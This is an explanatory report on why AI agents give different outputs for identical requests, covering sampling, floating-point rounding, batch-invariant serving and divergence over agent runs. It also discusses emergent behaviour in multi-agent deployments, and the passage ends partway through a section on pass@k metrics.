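# Nondeterminism and emergent behaviour in AI agents deployed at large scale

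## Agents, determinism and emergence: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task in repeated steps and acts through other software. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Agents can surprise the people who run them in two ways. A single agent given the same instruction twice may do different things, which engineers call nondeterminism. Many agents that affect one another may also produce a collective result that nobody designed, which researchers call emergent behaviour. Either can occur without the other. Agents that act identically every time can still fail together, and the combined output of many agents can stay steady even when each one varies a good deal between attempts, because the variations partly cancel.

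### The agent loop

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent access to the stock records, a wholesaler's catalogue and an ordering system, with one instruction, "keep the shop stocked". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes what the agent does next as a loop of planning, acting and observing.

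The model receives the owner's instruction and a description of the available tools, then writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The reply might contain a plan (find out what is running low) and then a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a program and the values to pass to it. Here the tool call is a query for the number of milk cartons in stock. The model cannot open the stock records itself, so the surrounding software, called the harness, reads the tool call, runs the query and adds the answer, 12 cartons, to the text. The model receives this longer text and writes the next step. Over a few more rounds, the agent looks up weekly sales and compares prices. It then orders 48 cartons, receives a confirmation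 and stops.

The context is all the text the model receives at one step: the instruction, the earlier steps, any retrieved documents and any messages from other people or agents. A run is one attempt at the task, from instruction to end. The trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in a run. Two runs can follow different trajectories and end in the same order for 48 cartons, so an owner who looks only at the orders may miss a lot of variation that an engineer would see by reading every step.

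A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. The loop allows an agent to try a second wholesaler when the first has run out. It also makes every observation part of the next step's input, so the shop's records and the wholesaler's prices are as much a part of the agent's input as the owner's four words. Reid and colleagues use the word "plan" for a pattern of output that people would associate with planning, without claiming that the system understands what it is doing.

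### Determinism and hidden inputs

A system is deterministic if each input has exactly one output. Most of the confusion about determinism comes from disagreement about what counts as input. Let *u* be what the user supplies and *h* everything else that affects the result, so that the output is *y* = *f*(*u*, *h*). For the purchasing agent, *u* is the instruction, and *h* includes the stock record, the day's prices, the version of the model, any instructions the software company has added that the user can't see, and how busy the provider's servers are. A hidden input is any part of *h* that the user neither sees nor sets.

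Suppose the agent always orders enough milk to bring the stock up to 60 cartons. If the record shows 12, it orders 48; if the record shows 20, it orders 40. An operator who logs the record sees that the same record always leads to the same order. The owner, who types the same instruction every morning and never opens the record, sees 48 on some days and 40 on others. If the record shows 12 on three days in ten and 20 on the other seven, the owner gets 48 cartons with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. The function *f* involves no chance in this example, so these probabilities come entirely from the record, which the owner does not see. In general, the probability of an output *y* given *u* is the sum of the probabilities of all the hidden states *h* for which *f*(*u*, *h*) = *y*.

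Random choice of tokens fits the same scheme. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, which fixes the whole sequence in advance. An operator who records the seed and every other input can in principle reproduce the output exactly, while to anyone without the seed the output looks random. Calling an agent deterministic therefore makes little sense without specifying for whom, or relative to which inputs. Operators may also lack some of the inputs, because a firm that sells a purchasing agent often rents the underlying model from another company and cannot observe that company's machines.

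*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, instead calls an agent probabilistic when nobody can predict the outcome of an action because the agent has many internal parameters, outside influences and possible states, and its current state is unknown. It calls a heating controller deterministic. This definition reasonably describes how probabilistic agents look from outside, but it groups an agent that reads an unseen database with one that draws random numbers. The two need different remedies, because recording the state of the database explains the variation only for the first.

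Repeating a run exactly is harder with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent's actions change its own future inputs. Once the 48 cartons arrive, the stock record changes, so tomorrow's run starts from different data even if the instruction is the same. An exact repeat requires first restoring the records to their earlier state.

### Randomness, sensitivity, underspecification and emergence

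When an owner complains that the agent did something odd, any of four causes may lie behind it.

Randomness is variation that remains when everything the tester can control stays the same. With identical wording, stock and prices, the agent might order 48 cartons on nine runs and 60 on the tenth. Reid and colleagues point out that systems of agents can also end differently when rerun from exactly the same state, so testers need many runs before they can draw statistical conclusions.

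Sensitivity means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. A deterministic system can also be sensitive. The owner might get 48 cartons every time with "keep the shop stocked" and 90 every time with "keep the store stocked", and fixing the random seed would not change this. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes of wording among the known weaknesses of language models, along with fabricating answers and losing track of the task, and add that these weaknesses remain hard to characterise scientifically.

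Underspecification is a property of the instruction. "Keep the shop stocked" leaves out the budget, the shelf life of milk, the size of the fridge and the week the shop closes in August, so an order for 48 cartons of milk and an order for 480 both satisfy it. An agent may fill the gap the same way on every run, in which case repeating the task will not expose the problem. Reid and colleagues use a wider term, the "specification-execution gap", for the difference between what a person meant and how the agent interpreted it while running. The term also covers misreadings of clear instructions. They warn that AI systems can interpret tasks in ways no human employee would, especially when the instruction relies on an unstated assumption, such as that the agent will solve the problem in a conventional way.

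Emergence needs more than one agent. The standard example is a traffic jam, which involves no AI. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes lightly. The driver behind reacts a moment late and brakes a little harder, the next one harder still, and some way back the cars come to a halt. The band of stopped cars then travels backwards along the road, even though each car only moves forwards. No driver intended the jam, and it is a property of the group of cars rather than of any single car. It can also form without chance. In a computer simulation where every car follows the same fixed rule for keeping its distance, slightly uneven gaps at the start can be enough to set off the wave.

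Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. This definition is too strong if it is read as ruling out explanation altogether. An engineer who knows the braking rule can predict the jam by simulating many cars together, but not by studying one car on an empty road. Reid and colleagues require only that the behaviour arises from interaction and that no single agent shows it in isolation. This weaker definition is more useful here because it leaves room for testing a system before release. Emergence is not bad in itself. Darius and colleagues judge an effect by the purpose of the whole system, and they note that good or bad behaviour by each component does not guarantee a result of the same kind overall.

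Researchers use the phrase "emergent abilities" in a different sense, for skills, such as arithmetic with long numbers, that large language models show and smaller models of the same design lack. They dispute how far the apparent jumps come from the way the tests are scored. This sense involves comparing separate models of different sizes, with no interaction between them. A group of agents can show emergent behaviour in the traffic-jam sense even if they all run on one small, well-understood model.

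Agents can interact only if one can affect what another does or knows, and Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system by this condition. One agent can affect another through a message, a direct request between programs, or a file that both read and write. Two copies of the same purchasing agent, each with its own context, count as two agents, and they interact once one copy's orders change the stock that the other finds at the wholesaler.

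### How many agents exist, and how many deal with each other

Public figures from late 2026 show very large numbers of agents but very few documented interactions between agents with different owners. The largest count comes from Microsoft (2026), which announced on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, since its launch in May. Microsoft counted these registrations itself, and the total includes agents built on other companies' platforms. It does not show whether or how often the registered agents run, or how many affect one another.

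According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and it analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the same disclosure, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number of agents as over 30,000. An AI developer is not a typical user of agents, so the figure is better evidence of how many agents one organisation can run than of how many most organisations use.

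Surveys suggest that ordinary companies are far behind. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, of 1,719 respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, 12 per cent were scaling up agents in IT and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Inc. Russia describes a Deloitte survey of 501 business leaders in which about 15 per cent claimed large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, while 42 per cent were still testing a small number. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026. Deloitte's 15 per cent looks high by comparison, which may well be because managers describe agents as coordinated when one department oversees them all, even if the agents never exchange a message. Reid and colleagues mention two exceptions: coding tools that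 start several worker agents on parts of one job, and office agents that come into contact through shared documents, calendars or code. The second kind of contact is unplanned and can link agents whose owners believe they are separate.

When agents work across company boundaries, they usually deal with a person or a website rather than another agent. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers' side is still human. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes a live pilot in which a buyer's payment agent logs in to a supplier's payment portal, which recognises the agent and lets it settle an approved invoice. The documented cases of agents bargaining with each other over real goods are small. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment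 in which Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings in an internal market. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, all within one company and with models from one developer.

Firms with a commercial interest in trade between agents still describe it as a future development. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026) called systems in which agents complete transactions with each other "not practical yet", largely because people do not trust agents with binding prices. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026), buyers' and suppliers' agents "may eventually" negotiate payment terms.

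No public account found up to November 2026 describes a supply chain or consumer service in which millions of language-model agents interact. Such a system remains a projection, though companies have little reason to publish details of private deployments. Other kinds of programs do interact in large markets. Reid and colleagues cite retail pricing systems that react to competitors' live prices many times a day, and advertising exchanges where automated bids clear in milliseconds. They add that the big advertising platforms do not yet use language-model agents for this.

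### Who governs the whole

How much anyone can do about emergent behaviour depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a chain with 200 shops might run a purchasing agent in each, with head office writing all the instructions and able to stop all the agents at once. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by an intermediary such as a marketplace. If the chain's agents bought from suppliers' agents in such an environment, head office could change only its own agents. In open environments, no authority governs all the agents. An agent that searches the web for a cheaper wholesaler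 may meet an unknown agent whose owner has agreed to no common rules, and Reid and colleagues advise treating any such agent as a possible adversary. Some order can still develop if participants voluntarily adopt common standards, for instance for proving an agent's identity, but Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for this as largely immature.

Because the weakest link sets the category, one outside agent is enough to change it. Reid and colleagues caution that a company which built a service for human customers may believe it governs the entire system even though some customers have begun to send their own agents. This is somewhat at odds with their statement that an organisation enters the federated or open setting by choosing to operate there, since the company in their example has changed nothing.

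Emergent behaviour is on their list of risks even in the first setting, so owning every agent does not prevent it. But a single owner can assemble the whole system for a test and change the rule that all the agents follow. Participants in a marketplace can do this only jointly, since each firm has only its own records. If purchasing agents fell into a pattern like the traffic jam, the chain could rewrite its ordering rule overnight in all 200 shops, and the marketplace could change its terms of trade. On the open web, nobody could make either change.

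## Why identical requests to a language model give different outputs

A language model can answer the same request differently for two main reasons. First, the software usually picks each token partly at random. Second, the probabilities it picks from can shift slightly between requests, because computers round as they add, and a busy server adds numbers in a different order from a quiet one. Outputs can therefore still vary when the random choice is switched off, although many users expect that setting to be deterministic.

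### From scores to a token

Consider the shop's purchasing agent as it writes the number of milk cartons to order. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a setting that, as Noble explains in *What is LLM Temperature?* (2024), controls how random the text is. Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance:

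| Token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 60 | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 36 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

To sample a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 produces an order for 48 cartons, one between 0.665 and 0.910 produces an order for 60, and anything higher produces an order for 36. Two separate requests then produce the same order about 51 per cent of the time. They always produce the same order if they use the same seed and the probabilities are identical.

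At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so it would always produce the same text if the scores never changed.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The scores change because each one is the result of a long series of additions and multiplications, and computers keep only a limited number of digits at each step. They store most of these numbers in floating-point form, as a few significant digits and an exponent, like 3.45 × 10³. When a computer adds a small number to a large one, it drops the last digits of the small number.

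Suppose a computer kept three significant digits. The score for "60" is 10.1, and the score for "48" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. The order in which the computer adds these five numbers determines which score is higher. If it starts from 10.0 and adds the contributions one by one, it rounds each result of 10.04 back to 10.0, so the total stays at 10.0 and "60" has the higher score. If it adds the four contributions first, it gets 0.16, then 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2, so "48" has the higher score.

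If only these two tokens are possible, the change of order raises the probability of "48" at temperature 1 from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent, too small a difference to notice in a handful of orders. At temperature 0, the same change makes the agent order 48 cartons instead of 60 every time. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can change which one is always chosen.

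Real models work with more digits than this, but many run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fraction. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 as an example. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding either of them to 1.0 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the fraction, both orders give the same result.

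In one recorded near-tie, a model answering the same question gave the word "have" a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent in one run, but gave "have" 43.91 per cent and "know" 49.75 per cent in another. A single rounding step could produce this shift of about three points. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and two scores that differ by 0.125 have probabilities in the ratio 1.13 to 1, the same ratio as 49.75 to 43.91.

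### Why server load changes the order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for why identical requests give different outputs misses the main cause. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that calculate at the same time. According to this explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The article quotes a version from Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the differences to how the GPU schedules parallel tasks.

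In He's test, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, and all 1,000 results were identical to the last bit, even though many cores worked on them at once. Some operations add results in the order they arrive, but a language model typically uses none of them when it generates text. There is usually enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. Where several cores share a sum, the software combines their subtotals in a fixed order.

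The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. A GPU that worked on one request at a time would sit mostly idle, so the server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. The batch grows and shrinks with the load, and the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, but each repeated exactly when the lab ran the code again.

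Each user's output therefore depends partly on the other requests in the batch, which the user cannot see, although no text leaks from one request to another. Servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem.

Three operations inside the model are sensitive to the batch, because each involves long sums:

- **Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires adding up their squares. In a large batch, each core takes a whole list and adds the squares in one sequence. In a small batch some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split a list among several cores and add up their subtotals.
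- **Matrix multiplication** produces a table in which every entry is a sum of products. The software cuts the table into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. If the batch is too small to provide enough tiles, it splits the sums themselves, or switches to a processor instruction that adds in a different order.
- **Attention** combines information from the earlier tokens in the context. Here the order can also depend on how the server cuts up a single request, since it may process a long text in pieces or reuse stored results from a previous request that began with the same words. This matters for agents, which send a growing context at every step, most of it unchanged from the step before.

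*CoRun* (2026) defines an operation as batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on the other requests in its batch or on its position among them. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by fixing the order of addition in all three operations. For attention, it fixed the size of the pieces rather than their number, so 1,000 earlier tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

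Even if every version of an operation is batch-invariant, the same request can give different outputs. Serving software often keeps several fast versions of an operation and chooses among them according to the batch, and these versions can round differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also fixes the values that determine this choice.

### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0 and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With the batch-invariant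 code, all 1,000 responses were identical.

This is strong evidence for the cause, since changing the order of addition removed all of the variation. It is weaker evidence of how much the variation matters, because it involves one prompt and both continuations are true (Queens is part of New York City). Xin and colleagues ran a better test of that by sending 1,319 school maths problems to a server at temperature 0 under three loads: eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. With one model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With another, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Load alone therefore changed the answer to between 1 and 3 per cent of the problems. Each model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points, because correct answers gained at one load largely offset those lost at another.

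Changing the hardware as well can have a larger effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper, Yuan and colleagues ran four models on maths and programming tests at temperature 0, using twelve combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, they report variation of up to 9 per cent in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

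Both figures are standard deviations, so the full range is wider. If twelve scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst are at least 17 points apart. The spread is this large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Yuan and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently.

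The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less on AIME'24 than the reasoning models, with standard deviations below 2 points for accuracy and about 210 tokens or less for answer length. Their answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, while the reasoning models could write up to 32,768. A longer text has more places where two tokens can be almost equally likely, and once the model picks a different token, it generates the rest from a different text. An agent also makes tool calls and receives their results, which can make a small difference grow further.

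Yuan and colleagues propose making the rounding finer. Moving from BF16 to FP32 adds 16 bits to the fraction, so the steps between neighbouring numbers become 65,536 times smaller and rounding errors rarely change which token ranks first. On MATH500, the reasoning model's answers diverged between configurations on more than 90 per cent of problems in BF16 and on 2.2 per cent in FP32. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each calculation. It used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged. They recommend that people who test models average many sampled runs if the budget allows, and use FP32 if it only allows a single greedy run.

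LayerCast uses higher precision to reduce the effect of changes in the order of arithmetic operations, including those caused by different hardware, but it can't guarantee identical text. Batch-invariant code does guarantee identical text on a given machine, though it doesn't make rounding more precise.

### Deterministic serving in late 2026

By late 2026 the two main open-source programs for running language models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, both offered a deterministic mode that was off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labelled its mode a beta version in November 2026. According to the page, the developers have verified the mode on dozens of models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but it may run more slowly.

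SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the group that develops SGLang, describes the method. The software calculates a random-looking number for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. According to SGLang's documentation, the same seed also always leads to the same choice, but Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs still changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used temperature 0 or a restricted form of sampling. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary sampling.

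The main obstacle to using batch-invariant code has been speed. In the original Thinking Machines test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant code and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention operation. LMSYS soon reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent, but still recommended batch-invariant code mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

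Later measurements under more realistic traffic show larger slowdowns. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. The highest figures come from overloaded servers with growing queues, so the slowdown would be smaller on a server with spare capacity. *BlockLock* (2026) also reports that vLLM's mode more than doubles the normal delay. These figures don't show that the software has become slower since 2025, because LMSYS timed a fixed set of 256 requests on one GPU, whereas Xin and colleagues simulated customers sending requests to a server with four.

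One customer's request for repeatable output can also slow down other customers' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one deterministic request forced the whole batch onto the slower code and cut the server's throughput by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why operators largely confine deterministic serving to debugging and verification.

Several 2026 designs try to avoid the slowdown that determinism causes. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then checks it using a fixed order of addition and regenerates any tokens that differ. *BlockLock* keeps the batch shape constant instead of changing the arithmetic, and reports an added delay of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent with batches of four. *CoRun* pads incomplete batches for the same purpose. Xin and colleagues report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. So far, these figures all come from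 the methods' designers, but if independent tests confirm them, speed will no longer be a good reason to leave determinism off.

Customers of commercial services depend on the provider for any guarantee of identical outputs, and most providers promise less than that. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its seed setting as a "best effort". The company returns a code called a system fingerprint with each response so that customers can tell when the servers have changed, but warns that outputs may occasionally differ even when the seed and fingerprint match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, calls such differences "not uncommon". Anthropic notes in the documentation for its programming tools that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Cohere, a Canadian provider, says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but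 adds that this may no longer hold after it updates the model.

Some of the newest models don't accept these settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support custom temperatures. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can produce an error. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, documentation for a program that passes requests to many providers, describes the same restriction on the larger Claude Opus 5. Customers of these models may therefore be unable to request greedy decoding. GPT-6 Astra also no longer reports the probabilities of its tokens, which customers could use to spot near-ties.

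### What deterministic serving does not fix

Batch invariance holds only as long as the machine and the software stay the same. The order in which numbers are added can change with the type of GPU and the number of GPUs. A company that runs its agents in two data centres may therefore get different texts from the same request, even if each data centre's output is repeatable. Xin and colleagues state that their outputs match only within one deployment, and retuning their system for different traffic can also change the text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes getting identical results on different types of GPU by restricting all the arithmetic to one standard operation that every type rounds in the same way.

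A provider can also change the model while its name stays the same, which can alter outputs far more than rounding errors do. OpenAI's chat-latest name, for example, points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI replaced that model in August, October and November 2026. It advises companies to build products on its other models, but those can change too. On 25 September, OpenAI corrected an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. It announced all of these changes publicly, but a program that calls the model by name would receive different outputs without warning.

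Repeatable output can still be wrong. If the purchasing agent misjudges how much milk the shop needs, a deterministic server will reproduce the mistake every time the agent receives the same text. Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical text, so the agent remains as sensitive as before to small changes in the wording or the stock record.

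## How small differences grow over an agent's run

When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, the choice between them can lead an agent to a different tool call, result and plan, because each output becomes part of the next input. But runs that take different paths can still reach the same outcome, so paths and outcomes are worth measuring separately.

Suppose the shop owner starts two runs of the purchasing agent from identical records. In one run the model writes "check last week's sales", and in the other "check recent sales". "Last week" leads to a query covering seven days, which shows 210 cartons of milk sold. "Recent" leads to a query covering three days, one of them a bank holiday, which shows 40. The two contexts now contain different facts, so the model computes different probabilities for every later token. The orders can differ widely even if no further random choice occurs.

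If two runs that have been identical so far diverge with probability *d* at each step, the probability that they are still identical after *n* steps is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* = 2 per cent, about 36 per cent of pairs are still identical after 50 steps and fewer than 2 per cent after 200. Reducing *d* to 0.2 per cent raises the 50-step figure to 90 per cent. Real runs do not diverge at a constant rate, and in the measurements below most pairs diverge near the beginning.

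### Different paths, same outcome

Two runs that look up sales and prices in a different sequence can still both order 48 cartons. The shop's records then end up the same, although the runs' contexts still differ because the earlier text stays in them. If one in ten of the 64 per cent of pairs that diverge within 50 steps ended with different orders, that would be only 6.4 per cent of all pairs.

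*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared paths and outcomes on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Six models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. Identical lists score 1, and a list of four calls scores 0.75 against the same list with one call removed. The average score was 0.87. The values that the agents passed to the tools, such as search words and dates, were less similar, averaging 0.69. The final messages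 to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons.

Success was significantly related to differences in the choice of tools, but not to differences in the values passed to them. Combinations of model and task with a tool similarity of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time, against 61.2 per cent for the rest. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since a hard task can make an agent both vary and fail. Yagubyan calls the variation in values benign. That seems right for a capital letter in a name search, but not for the number of cartons, which is the most important value a purchasing agent passes to a tool.

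Error messages help runs that have diverged to converge again. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that writes data-processing code, runs it and returns any error message to the model for another try. The code succeeded 65 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 95 per cent after three revisions. Two runs that begin with different faulty programs can therefore both finish with a working one.

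Mistakes that produce no error message can spread to later steps. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate business software through a browser, traces one such mistake by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to create a customer record for a company, Arcturus Digital, in an accounting program. It also typed in the name of a contact, Elena Vasquez, and the program saved her as the customer. The agent wrote in its notes that it had created the company, then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record. The customer check was worth 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 points because four later checks depended on that record.

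Shi and colleagues also calculate how small risks add up. If a task has 12 checks and the agent passes each one independently with probability 0.95, it passes all 12 with probability 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. In their own example, however, failures are not independent. When one mistake causes several failures, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs are fully correct than this formula predicts for the same average pass rate.

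### Differences that come from outside the model

Tool results that vary, such as a wholesaler's price, are hidden inputs that can make runs diverge even under greedy decoding, as Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) of the software company SAP note in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*.

Timing can make runs diverge even if the data stay the same. Many online services issue links and access codes that expire, limit the number of requests per minute, or close for maintenance. If a busy model server delays a run by half a minute, a link may expire before the agent uses it. The agent then has to request a new one, and its context contains an error message that a faster run would not have received. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 33 tasks around such limits in *CONTRACTBENCH* and found that the best of 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 77.8 per cent of its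 attempts. The tests use a simulated clock, so this figure measures how well agents cope with the limits, not how often the limits make runs diverge in practice.

The harness can add three more differences:

- **Parallel tools.** If the agent queries two wholesalers at once and the harness adds the answers in order of arrival, the model may receive the same facts in a different order on each run. The harness can prevent this by sorting the answers before it adds them.
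- **Memory.** Some agents keep notes from earlier runs. If yesterday's run recorded that a wholesaler delivers late, today's run starts with that note in its context.
- **Summarised context.** When the context grows too long, many harnesses have the model write a summary and then delete the original text. One summary may keep the size of the shop's fridge and another may drop it. Summaries could also bring runs back together, since two differently worded histories can shrink to the same few facts.

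How much these three contribute is largely unknown. The largest study of repeated agent runs used only harnesses that keep the full context, and left context summaries for future work.

### 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 reported software problems. For each problem, the agent has to change the code so that it passes automated tests. The researchers combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem. The 60,000 runs contain 1.88 million tool calls.

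The best and worst of ten identical runs through the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who tests each version only once could therefore mistake luck for an improvement of two or three points. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved ± the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
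|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier in any of the six rows. It is unclear whether it made them less steady, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, by 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other. Devstral-2's score differed by almost 29 points between the two harnesses, more than it varied with temperature or between repeated runs.

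Runs still diverged early at temperature 0, which helps to explain why it achieved so little. With the nano-agent harness, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the first difference typically moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. Agents went on to produce and read thousands more tokens, so in either case nearly the whole run came after the first difference. Bjarnason and colleagues report that trajectories often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens, and that the first difference typically falls within the first 1 per cent.

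In one example, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs produced the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent assumed a file path, searched only that file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

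The example shows how a change of wording can lead to a different tool call. It is weaker evidence that the wording decided the outcome, because the two runs could have diverged again at any later step. Testing whether it did would require continuing the run many times from each version of the 94th token and comparing the failure rates.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score of 34.4 per cent could mean that an agent solves the same third of the tasks every time, or that it has a one-in-three chance on each. Two measures help to tell these cases apart. For a task that the agent solves with probability *p*, and for *k* independent runs,

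pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

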